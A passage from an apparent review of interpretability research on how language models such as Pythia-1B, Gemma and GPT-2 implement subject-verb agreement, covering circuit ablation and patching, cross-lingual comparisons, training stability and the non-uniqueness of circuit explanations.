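| Layer 15, neuron 3382 | −0.08 | 1.22 | Opposes |
| Layer 15, neuron 6710 | −0.07 | 0.77 | Opposes |
| Layer 15, neuron 2305 | 1.46 | −0.10 | Opposes |

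Neuron 1160 is active after plural subjects and makes "are", "were" and "have" more probable and "is", "was" and "has" less probable. Neuron 4146 is active after singular subjects and has the opposite effect. By this point, the model has active signals for both singular and plural.

Five of the eight neurons work against agreement. Neuron 2511, for example, is active after plural subjects but makes the plural verb less probable. Ablating any one of the five increases the agreement gap by 2.7% to 7.0%, and ablating all five increases it by 24.7%, from 3.48 to about 4.34. These neurons may keep the model from becoming too confident, but Yao and colleagues did not test this. The researchers kept them in the circuit because they wanted it to represent what the model does, including the parts that lower its score.

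### Calculating necessity and sufficiency

On the 192 test pairs, the normal agreement gap is +3.48 for base sentences and −3.48 for source sentences. Mean ablation of the whole circuit reduces the base gap to +0.76, and patching the circuit from the source sentence changes it to −2.29. This gives

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 2.72 / 3.48 ≈ 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 ≈ 83%

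Ablating the circuit makes the correct verb form only about twice as probable as the wrong one, down from 32 times. Patching the circuit makes the wrong form about ten times as probable as the correct one.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues also ablated and patched the circuit's whole scope, their term for head 7 together with all the MLP neurons in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 at the last word. The scope includes 114,688 neurons. Its necessity was 83% and its sufficiency 88%. The circuit comes close to these scores with about one in 6,000 of these neurons.

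This comparison makes the 18 neurons look more important than they are, because both sets include the head. Ablating the head alone leaves a gap of +1.15, and patching it alone gives a gap of −1.25, so the head by itself has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. Adding all 114,688 neurons lowers those gaps by another 0.57 and 1.39. Adding only the 18 lowers them by 0.39 and 1.04, about 70% and 75% as much, which is still a large share for so few neurons.

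Little information about number seems to bypass the circuit through the other neurons in the scope. When Yao and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with activations from random sentences and left the circuit untouched, the gap was 3.68 if the random sentence's subject had the same number as the original subject and 3.54 if it had the opposite number.

It is less clear how much of the head's signal comes from the ten plural detectors. Patching the circuit replaces the head's output directly, so the score would include the head's full effect even if the ten neurons contributed nothing to that output. A separate experiment tested neurons at the subject without the head, adding them in order of rank. It took about 31 neurons to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency, so the ten in the circuit would probably fall short of that threshold on their own.

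### One dimension inside the head

At the last word, the head's weighted sum of values is a list of 256 numbers. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction in this list that controls the verb.

| Part of the head's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The one direction | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

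One direction accounts for the head's whole effect on agreement, and the rest of the output slightly favours the wrong verb. Three searches from different random starting points gave almost identical scores.

The direction has slightly more effect than the full list, but a difference of three or four percentage points gives little reason to suspect that the patch works through a route the model does not normally use.

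### New sentences and new words

A circuit found with one template might work only for that template. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the same 18 neurons and head on other sentences:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
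| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The scores for relative clauses are about as good as those for the original template. But the noun inside the relative clause was always singular, so the sentences included no plural attractors, which cause more errors in people.

The circuit is least necessary for "The guard", where nothing separates the subject from the verb. The subject's number is already in the stream from which the model predicts the verb, so there is presumably less need for a head to move it.

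For the Wikipedia test, the researchers collected 80 sentences such as "The origins of Imagism are" and wrote a version of each with the opposite grammatical number, such as "The origin of Imagism is". This is the most convincing of the tests because the sentences vary much more than the templates do, and their subjects are mostly things and abstractions instead of people.

The circuit also works for new words in the original template. Its sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms, such as "runs" and "run". Adding adjectives or an opening phrase like "At the office" left sufficiency between 81% and 88%, so the circuit does not depend on the subject being the second word of the sentence.

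In another test, the patched activations came from a different type of sentence, usually with a different subject noun. Activations from sentences like "The pilots that liked the doctor" had a sufficiency of 97% when patched into sentences like "The guard near the doctors". Patching in the other direction gave 78%. Activations from sentences like "The guard" had a sufficiency of only 53% to 59% when patched into the other three types.

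The circuit fails when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The full model handles these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70. But patching the circuit only reduces the gap to 0.56, so the original verb still scores higher on average, and sufficiency is 42%.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last word may work only when that word ends a noun phrase. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that the circuit's sufficiency is 80% for "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends with a verb. The problem may be more specific to adverbs or to the words that usually follow them. To investigate, one could keep the plural detectors and the head and look for other neurons that respond to the head's signal at the adverb. Pythia-1B follows the agreement rule in these sentences largely through parts outside the circuit.

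### Choices and omissions

Yao and colleagues present the circuit as a sparse picture of one route through the model, and do not claim that it is the complete mechanism or the smallest possible circuit. They chose which layers and words to include, and chose to build the circuit around a single head, add some neurons by hand, stop pruning after three rounds and keep the neurons that oppose agreement. Another team could make the same measurements and reasonably end up with a somewhat different list of neurons.

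The most important component they omit is the MLP in layer 0, the first layer. Ablating it at the subject reduced the probability of the correct verb to about 44% of its normal value, whereas ablating the MLP in layer 5 made almost no difference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first layer may construct the number feature, which the circuit then transports. If so, the circuit starts only after the model has encoded "guards" as plural. But the evidence for this is weak, because damaging the model's processing of the noun in general could cause the same drop. The number feature might also come partly from the embedding.

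The circuit also leaves out head 2 of layer 15, the runner-up in the search, which provides a weaker second route for number.

Head 7 also gets information about the subject's number through the preposition. Patching only what the head takes from the preposition has about half as much effect as patching only what it takes from the subject, so some of this information must have moved from "guard" to "near" before layer 13. The circuit includes the head's whole output, and therefore what arrives by this route, but it leaves out the neurons at the preposition and whatever moved the information there.

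Other omissions matter less. For example, ablating attention from the subject to itself lowers the gap only from 3.48 to 3.43.

### Heads, neurons or learned features

Other researchers have looked for agreement circuits made of different units. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) searched only for attention heads and left the MLPs intact. When 12 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads worked normally and the rest carried activations from random sentences, the model chose the correct verb after a singular name like "Alice" 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model.

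This does not show that the 12 heads carry out agreement, because the correct form was always singular in this test. A model that always preferred "walks" to "walk" would have scored 100%. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", Africa expanded the circuit to 23 heads, but its accuracy was 53%, close to guessing, compared with 88% for the full model. A version that also had to handle negation, past tense and other variations needed 125 heads and reached 80%, compared with 100% for the full model. Africa gives the missing MLPs and the search method as possible reasons for the poor results. The search added heads one at a time, so it could miss heads that help only in combination.

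Attention heads are more useful for studying where information moves. Gidi and colleagues, for example, use them to compare agreement across languages within the same model.

Marks and colleagues used learned features instead. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

activations = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + constant + error

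Each *v* is a direction, called a feature, and each *f* is the amount of that feature present. The dictionary has 64 times as many features as the list has numbers, but most of the amounts are zero for any given word. Ideally, each feature represents one thing that people can recognise, such as a plural noun. The error term is whatever the features do not reproduce, which is between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations.

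To score a circuit, Marks and colleagues ablated everything outside it and measured its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with everything ablated) / (normal gap − gap with everything ablated)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's normal preference for the correct verb. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards, because the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit.

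They also examined a circuit of 86 features and error terms for agreement across a relative clause. Some of its features detect the subject's number and directly favour matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move information about the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit is small enough to read, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, so most of the model's preference for the correct verb comes from parts outside it.

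The comparison with 1,500 neurons overstates the advantage of learned features, because Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single entry in a list of activations. An entry in an MLP's output combines contributions from all the MLP neurons in that layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, counted the MLP neurons before their contributions were combined. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also ranked the neurons with Relevance Patching, they needed only about 200 for nearly perfect faithfulness on the same kinds of sentences, which is similar to the number of learned features needed.

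Arora and colleagues also examined a larger circuit of 500 neurons, found with sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition, they found neurons in the middle layers that respond to whether nouns are singular or plural. At the last word, they found neurons in the last few layers that respond to the same distinction in verbs. This resembles the circuit in Pythia-1B but adds the preposition stage that Yao and colleagues left out. However, many of the automatic descriptions of these neurons have no obvious connection to grammatical number, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

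| Study | Model | What counts as a part | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | GPT-2 Small | Attention head | 12 | 65% accuracy on singular subjects (full model 70%) |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Learned feature or error term at one word | Under 100 | Faithfulness above 0.5 |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neuron at one word | About 200 | Faithfulness close to 1 |
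| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1B | MLP neuron at one word, or attention head | 18 neurons and 1 head | Necessity 78%, sufficiency 83% |

The studies count components differently, so the sizes can't be used to tell which one found the most compact mechanism. Arora and colleagues count a neuron twice if it matters at both the subject and the preposition, while Yao and colleagues count a whole head once, even though its output has 256 dimensions.

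The tests also differ. Yao and colleagues patched their circuit while the rest of the model worked normally, so the circuit could rely on the first layer's MLP and the neurons at the preposition. A faithfulness test like Arora and colleagues' would remove the contribution of every MLP neuron outside the circuit, and the circuit might then do much worse.

MLP neurons are part of the model, while features come from a second network that reproduces the model's activations imperfectly. But features may be easier to interpret. People rated the features that mattered most for agreement 62 out of 100 for interpretability on average, compared with 30 for neurons. These were again neurons in the broad sense that Marks and colleagues use, so the result does not show that MLP neurons are equally hard to interpret. The ten plural detectors in Pythia-1B, for example, are easier to interpret because they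 respond to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones.

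## Whether one mechanism serves all agreement

The agreement rule applies whether or not an adverb comes before the verb, but the circuit in Pythia-1B largely fails when one does. A mechanism found with one kind of sentence may handle only that kind, whereas Davies's causal common factor must operate in every case of the pattern. Researchers have tested how widely the mechanisms apply by varying the type of sentence, the kind of agreement and the language.

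Two cases of agreement share a location if the same parts of the network matter for both, and they share a function if the parts that matter in each do the same job. They can share one without the other. A head might copy grammatical number in English sentences and something else in Chinese ones, which would be one location with two functions. Or a network might have two heads that both copy the subject's number, one for English and one for Spanish. That network would implement the rule twice, like the network that had a separate agreement step for each verb. The whole rule has a single mechanism only if the same parts do the same job in every case.

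### Subjects next to the verb and further away

Finlayson and colleagues compared six types of sentence. In two, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses". In the others, one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. The researchers patched individual neurons, meaning single entries in a layer's output, and averaged the indirect effects of the top 5% in each layer.

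In GPT-2, the effects followed two patterns. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept growing towards the top layer. When anything came between the two words, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. A single adverb was enough to produce the second pattern, so distance mattered less than whether there was a gap. Transformer-XL, another model that processes text from left to right, had the same two patterns. XLNet, which is trained to process the words of a sentence in many different orders, had only the second. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms, one of them active only when the subject and verb are adjacent, and that XLNet has one.

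Part of this difference may arise because GPT-2 predicts a verb in the stream of the word before it. If that word is the subject, activations there can affect the verb at every layer. If other words separate the subject from the verb, changes at the subject no longer matter once an attention head has moved the number. An activation in the last layer can affect only the prediction made at its own word, so the zero effect there in separated cases suggests that the patched neurons were at the subject. The two patterns could therefore arise even if the same parts of the model registered the number and favoured the verb form in both cases. XLNet's results also fit this explanation. It predicts each word at that word's own position, so the subject's number has to move even when the verb comes next.

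This can't explain everything, because the two patterns also appear in models like BERT, which predict the verb at a masked position and never at the subject. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found them in separate BERT-type models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and in two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XGLM. They could not determine from their results whether a model has a single mechanism whose result it uses differently depending on the sentence, or two separate mechanisms.

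They tested whether the neurons behind the adjacent pattern merely store common word pairs. They patched neurons while the models completed pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", and compared the 30 most influential neurons with the top 30 for agreement. The two sets shared almost no neurons. By contrast, the top 30 for different types of agreement sentence overlapped far more than chance would produce. (Two random sets of 30 from multilingual BERT's 9,984 neurons would share at least one less than 9% of the time.) The overlap was still partial, so some neurons seem to be used for agreement in general and others only for certain sentence types.

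Finlayson and colleagues found that the neurons that matter for agreement overlap less between sentence types in XLNet than in GPT-2 or Transformer-XL. This also complicates the conclusion that XLNet has one mechanism for all sentences, because a single mechanism should use the same neurons in all of them. The layers at which neurons matter are therefore a poor way to count mechanisms, since different neurons in the same layers can produce agreement.

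The later work on Pythia models found that different sentence types share only some parts of the mechanism. In Pythia-1B, the circuit that Yao and colleagues found works when a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb and when nothing does, but largely fails when an adverb does. In GPT-2, adverbs gave the same pattern as any other intervening material, so the two models seem to group sentences differently.

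*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study the much smaller Pythia-70M. Removing the "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. The "singular" features had less effect, which suggests that the model mainly marks plurals and treats singular as the default, a pattern similar to that of the plural detectors in Pythia-1B. One feature in the fifth of the model's six layers helped to produce plural verbs only when other words separated the subject from the verb, so at least one part of the mechanism is specific to such sentences.

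Solinsky and Pakhomov also warn against testing with a single verb. A feature that affects the choice between "is" and "are" may relate to the progressive, as in "is running", rather than to number. They make the same point about nouns, since one feature in the embedding seemed to respond only to plural nouns for people, such as "children".

These results are compatible with a model that uses the same parts to represent the subject's number across sentences, but different routes to carry that number to the verb. They don't support the stricter view that exactly the same parts handle agreement in every sentence.

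### Units that respond to ungrammatical sentences

English has other kinds of agreement too. A determiner agrees with its noun, as in "this key" and "these keys", and an anaphor such as "herself" agrees with the noun it refers back to. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether these kinds of agreement use the same parts of a network. They borrowed a method from neuroscience, where researchers locate the brain regions that process faces by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects.

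They applied it to seven open models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters, using the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. A "unit" here is one entry in the residual stream after one layer. For each phenomenon, the method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and record the size of every unit's activation at the last token, ignoring its sign.
2. For each unit, calculate *t* = (*m_g* − *m_u*) / √(*s_g*²/*n* + *s_u*²/*n*). Here *m* is the average size and *s* the standard deviation over *n* grammatical (*g*) or ungrammatical (*u*) sentences.
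3. Keep the 1% of units with the highest *t*. In Gemma 3 4B, that is 870 of 87,040.

The division in the second step favours units that respond differently in a reliable way over units that merely vary a lot.

The selected units were consistent across sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each phenomenon's 1,000 sentence pairs in half and selected units from each half separately. The two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Random sets would share about 1%, and sets selected by comparing grammatical sentences with other grammatical sentences also shared about 1%.

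To test whether the models use these units, the researchers selected them using half of the pairs, ablated them and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The loss was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but averaged about 3.9 in the other five models. DeepSeek lost 0.76 points, less than half the average loss from ablating random units.

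The advantage over random units also depends on how many units are removed and what replaces them:

| Units ablated | Loss from selected units (points) | Loss from random units (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1%, set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

These figures are averages over the 67 phenomena, most of which are unrelated to agreement. They are reasonable evidence that the selected units matter in Gemma and Mistral, but weak evidence that they matter in the other models.

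The method is also likely to miss some of the mechanism. For example, "The keys are old" and "The keys is old" have the same subject, so a unit that only stored the subject's number would have nearly the same activation in both. The comparison would miss that unit and select those that respond to whether the verb matched. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting violations.

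### How much different kinds of agreement share

BLiMP has several tests for each kind of agreement. The table shows the average percentage of selected units that one test has in common with another, grouped by what the other test is about.

| Test | Same kind of agreement | Another kind of agreement | Other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.91 | 22.05 | 8.23 |
| Subject and verb | 40.29 | 23.17 | 6.78 |
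| Anaphor | 23.10 | 15.26 | 5.72 |

Different kinds of agreement share about three times as many units with each other as with the rest of grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models. They found little evidence that the same is true of most other categories linguists use, such as the rules for quantifiers.

But even two different tests of subject-verb agreement share only about 40% of their units, whereas two halves of a single test share at least 63%. More than half of the units selected for one test are therefore specific to something narrower than the rule.

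Some of the overlap between kinds of agreement may reflect a general response to unexpected words rather than agreement itself. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to this change had an average overlap of 13.33% with the agreement units, close to the 15.26% overlap between anaphor agreement and the other kinds.

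Counting shared units can also be misleading if the network stores grammatical number along a direction. Suppose a model has three units, and one kind of agreement uses the direction (1, 1, 0) while another uses (1, −1, 0). The two most important units are the same for both, so the overlap is 100%, but the directions are at right angles and a change along one has no effect on the other. Overlap can also be low when two kinds of agreement use the same direction. If that direction is spread thinly over thousands of units, small differences between the test sentences could put different units in the top 1%.

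A more direct test would be to ablate only the units that all three kinds of agreement share, and check whether accuracy falls on all three and nowhere else. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested the ablation of each set of units only on the phenomenon they had used to find it, and they list further interventions on the shared units as future work. The overlaps they found are evidence of shared location, but don't show whether the shared units do the same job for each kind of agreement.

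If determiner-noun and subject-verb agreement shared a mechanism, it would be broader than the rule sought in this research. It would cover "these keys" as well as "the keys are", so it would match a pattern something like "related words have the same number", and subject-verb agreement would be one application of it.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested Gemma in Russian and Chinese and report the same pattern in both, but the Chinese results do not fully support this. Chinese puts a classifier between a numeral and a noun, and the classifier has to suit the noun's meaning, for example its shape. The units for classifiers had only 0.54% in common with the units for the other kinds of agreement, which is below the 1% expected by chance. This isn't very surprising, because choosing a classifier has little to do with whether a noun is singular or plural. But it means that Gemma handles different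 kinds of what grammarians call "agreement" in different places.

### Comparing locations across languages

A multilingual model could learn agreement once for all its languages or separately for each. The answer depends partly on whether researchers compare layers or neurons. Mueller and colleagues found that the same layers matter for agreement in each language, but mostly different neurons. In XGLM, English and French shared more of their top 30 neurons than chance would produce for every type of sentence, though most of the neurons were still specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was rarely above chance.

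Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar mixture in Gemma. About 10% of the units for Russian agreement were also selected for English agreement, compared with about 2% for Chinese. Across 57 languages, they found that those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.46). In their wider set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Languages with similar grammar often have similar vocabularies, so grammar alone may not explain the correlation.

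Gidi and colleagues compared attention heads across 29 languages in six models from five families. They gave the models prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" and replaced each head's output with its output from a prompt with a different pronoun. In the tested cases, the verb changes with the pronoun in 24 of the languages but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish.

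They measured a head's importance in two ways:

target-logit recovery = score of the source's verb form after patching − its score before patching

minimal-pair recovery = (*D* after patching − *D* on the base) / (*D* on the source − *D* on the base)

where *D* is the score of the source's verb form minus that of the base's. Minimal-pair recovery is essentially the sufficiency score that Yao and colleagues used.

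Suppose patching a head raises the score of "speaks" from 5 to 6 and the score of "speak" from 7 to 8. Target-logit recovery is 1, so the head appears to matter. Minimal-pair recovery is 0, because the head has made the verb more likely without favouring either form. Only minimal-pair recovery isolates agreement, but it requires two different verb forms, so it can't be used for Swedish, where the form is "talar" after every pronoun.

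For each language, Gidi and colleagues mapped how much every head in the model mattered, and correlated the maps of different languages within the same model. With minimal-pair recovery, the correlation between languages that conjugate their verbs averaged 0.59. It was positive for every change of person and number they tested, ranging from 0.50 (changing "they" to "we") to 0.69 (changing "I" to "you"). With target-logit recovery, the maps were less similar and varied more. The models therefore seem to share more machinery across languages for choosing between verb forms than for predicting the verb as a whole.

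These maps show only the location of each head's effect. Gidi and colleagues ignored its sign, so a head that supported agreement in one language and opposed it in another would count as similar across the two.

### English as a bridge

Target-logit recovery does allow a comparison between languages with and without conjugation. The maps for two conjugating languages were much more similar than those for a conjugating and a non-conjugating language. But languages differ in many other ways, so a comparison within English is better controlled. Changing "I" to "he" changes "speak" to "speaks", but changing "I" to "you" doesn't change the verb, so cases with and without visible agreement can be compared using the same model and verbs.

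In all six models, the English map was closer to those of the conjugating languages when the English verb had to change. The shift was largest in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM, and small in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Gidi and colleagues therefore call English a bridge case, and conclude that sharing depends more on whether the model has to perform the same grammatical operation than on which language it is processing.

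Noise might account for some of this. When "I" becomes "you", the correct verb stays the same, so there may be very little for a patched head to restore. A map of tiny effects would be mostly noise and would correlate poorly with any other map, even if the same heads were involved. That could also explain why the non-conjugating languages had low correlations with each other. Comparing maps from two separate sets of prompts in the same language would show how reliable each map is.

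### From shared location to shared function

Gidi and colleagues measured where the 20 most important heads direct their attention when the model is about to predict the verb's ending. The heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in conjugating languages, compared with 18% in non-conjugating languages. This fits the idea that the heads fetch information about the subject when the verb requires it.

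They also took the heads that were in the top 20 for two languages and compared how each one divided its attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The similarity between languages averaged about 0.93, which they interpret as evidence of shared function. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because around 70% of the attention goes to "everything else" in every language. Even the average profiles of the conjugating and non-conjugating groups, which are supposed to contrast, correlate at 0.97.

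A head's attention shows only where it gets its information, so two heads that attend to the same pronoun might copy different things from it. The prompts also resemble grammar exercises more than ordinary text. Their subjects are always pronouns and they contain no attractors, so a model might handle them differently from a phrase like "The key to the cabinets".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested function more directly in Gemma 2B, using full sentences in English and Spanish. The head in layer 13 that adds the subject's number in English also has the largest effect in Spanish, and neuron 2069 responds to that head in both languages. A head in layer 17 works against agreement in both languages.

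They then added the number direction they had found with 50 English sentences to the head's output while the model processed Spanish sentences. After singular subjects, as in "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer"), this made plural verbs more likely than singular ones. Subtracting the direction after plural subjects had the opposite effect. In their example, "eran" and "son" ("were" and "are") replaced "era" and "es" ("was" and "is") among the likely next words, and most of the others stayed the same. The later layers evidently use the signal in the same way in both languages, which a map of important heads or an attention profile could not establish.

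The two languages still differ in the final layer, where the MLP contributes more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons, number 1138, is active only after plural subjects and favours plural verbs in several languages other than English, such as the French "ont" ("have") and the Italian "sembrano" ("seem"). Neuron 2069 wrongly makes "sembrano" more likely after singular subjects, so neuron 1138 may partly offset that error.

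Gemma 2B thus appears to have one number signal for both languages and partly separate steps for using it to choose a verb form. This is the best evidence so far that a single mechanism can serve more than one language, but it comes from one model and two related European languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also did not remove the direction to test whether agreement would fail, so the model may have other ways of choosing the correct Spanish verb form.

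## Whether the location found is unique and stable

The 18 neurons and one attention head in the complete example come from Pythia-1B at the end of its training. Yao and colleagues also searched the model at earlier stages of training, as well as ten copies of the smaller Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. If the agreement rule had one natural place in a transformer, they should find roughly the same parts each time.

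### Stable verbs, moving parts

Pythia-1B learned agreement by step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. At several later steps, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject and counted how many of the top ones they needed to reach at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
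|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The neuron counts are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The rise from 21 to 41 may therefore be estimation error, but the fall from 555 is far too large to be explained that way.

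Most of the neurons that mattered late in training had already contributed earlier, so training mainly concentrated the effect in them. Of the 21 neurons needed at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. The attention heads they acted through changed more. Using path patching, Yao and colleagues found that many neurons first acted through head 7 of layer 15 and later through head 7 of layer 13.

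This shift probably changed how the mechanism works as well as where it is. No neuron can respond to a head in layer 15, the last layer, so the early heads could only change the verb scores directly. The head in layer 13 instead acts partly through neurons in the two layers above it.

### Ten runs of the same design

The ten copies of Pythia-410M also learned agreement early, with a median accuracy of 96.9% at step 2,000. At that point they needed between 345 and 766 subject neurons. By the end of training, eight of the ten needed between 6 and 58. The decline was not steady, since two of these eight needed more neurons at the end than at step 50,000.

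The other two runs had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training. In one, the number of neurons needed for agreement rose from 12 at step 50,000 to 30 at the end, and none of the original 12 remained in the set. The model's performance on agreement showed no comparable drop, so this run is the best evidence that the location can change while behaviour stays steady. The other model lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and then relearned it. The number of neurons it needed rose from 35 to 255, and only one of the original 35 remained.

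In four of the ten runs, the leading head at step 2,000 still led at the end, but in the other six a different head had overtaken it. The final leaders' importance scores ranged from 32% to 88%. In three runs no head reached 50%, so speaking of "the" agreement head in those models would be misleading.

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head numbers can't be compared across separate runs, but depth can. Every final leading head was in the last third of the network, on average 83% of the way up, close to the 81% for Pythia-1B's layer 13. A researcher could use these results to predict roughly how deep the leading head will be in a new run, but not which head it will be or how much it will contribute to agreement.

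### Whether the algorithm stays the same

The parts could change while the algorithm they carry out stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) reported this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* for Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, for example, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over this function, and the model's performance stayed stable.

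As in the earlier John and Mary task, the model had to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the algorithm's three steps, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a last group favours the other name. Tigges and colleagues used path patching at many points in training to measure how much of the relevant effect passed through each step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

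They did not run this test on agreement, for which they measured only the models' behaviour and the membership and size of the circuits. Their result about stable algorithms therefore does not cover agreement. Extending it would require a description of the agreement algorithm specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. "Register the subject's number, carry it to the verb and favour the matching form" is too general, because any mechanism that gets agreement right must do all three. Under a more detailed description, Pythia-1B's algorithm seems to have changed, since the later version has neurons between the head and the output.

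### Many circuits that pass the same test

Even after training stops changing a network, there might be several equally good accounts of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

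The researchers first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network. They found 85, with an average of 536 interpretations per circuit in which every neuron consistently matched a logical operation. They then started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that, under intervention, behaved like the algorithms' inner steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

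The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. A circuit still passes the test if a useless part is added, so some of the 85 may contain others. The test also counts backups as separate circuits. In the earlier example with two heads that both carry number, head A alone, head B alone and the two together would each produce the normal agreement gap. These three circuits fit a single account in which either head is enough.

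The matches for two different algorithms are harder to explain away. Evans hoped that we could choose between theories that fit the same behaviour, such as Quine's two grammars, by looking at the behaviour's inner causes. In these networks, some competing theories all score perfectly on interventions, so we can't use those scores to choose between them.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the competing explanations have the same purpose and that passing the chosen test is enough to make an explanation valid. Méloux and colleagues discuss rejecting either one. People who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. If a unique explanation is needed, researchers could require several kinds of evidence, or an explanation that also accounts for the parts it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments,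 and Méloux and colleagues see no good reason to reject an account because it has one extra node.

One could also object that XOR is too simple, with only four possible inputs apart from noise. Agreement can be tested on countless sentences, and a language model uses the same weights for many other tasks. These additional constraints probably rule out some explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but it did not fall noticeably further beyond four functions. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

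### Mappings with too much freedom

To test whether a network carries out a given algorithm, researchers need a mapping between its activations and the algorithm's variables. For agreement, the algorithm might have one inner variable, the subject's number. Researchers replace the value of that variable with its value from another sentence, then use the mapping to convert the result back into activations. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then chooses the verb that the algorithm predicts. Patching along a direction replaces the value in the same way, using a linear mapping.

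Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as sentences do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
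- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every sentence has its own activations, a mapping can treat each sentence as a separate case, then convert the result into whatever activations produce the required verb. Such a mapping supplies the algorithm itself and needs little from the network except a unique label for each sentence.

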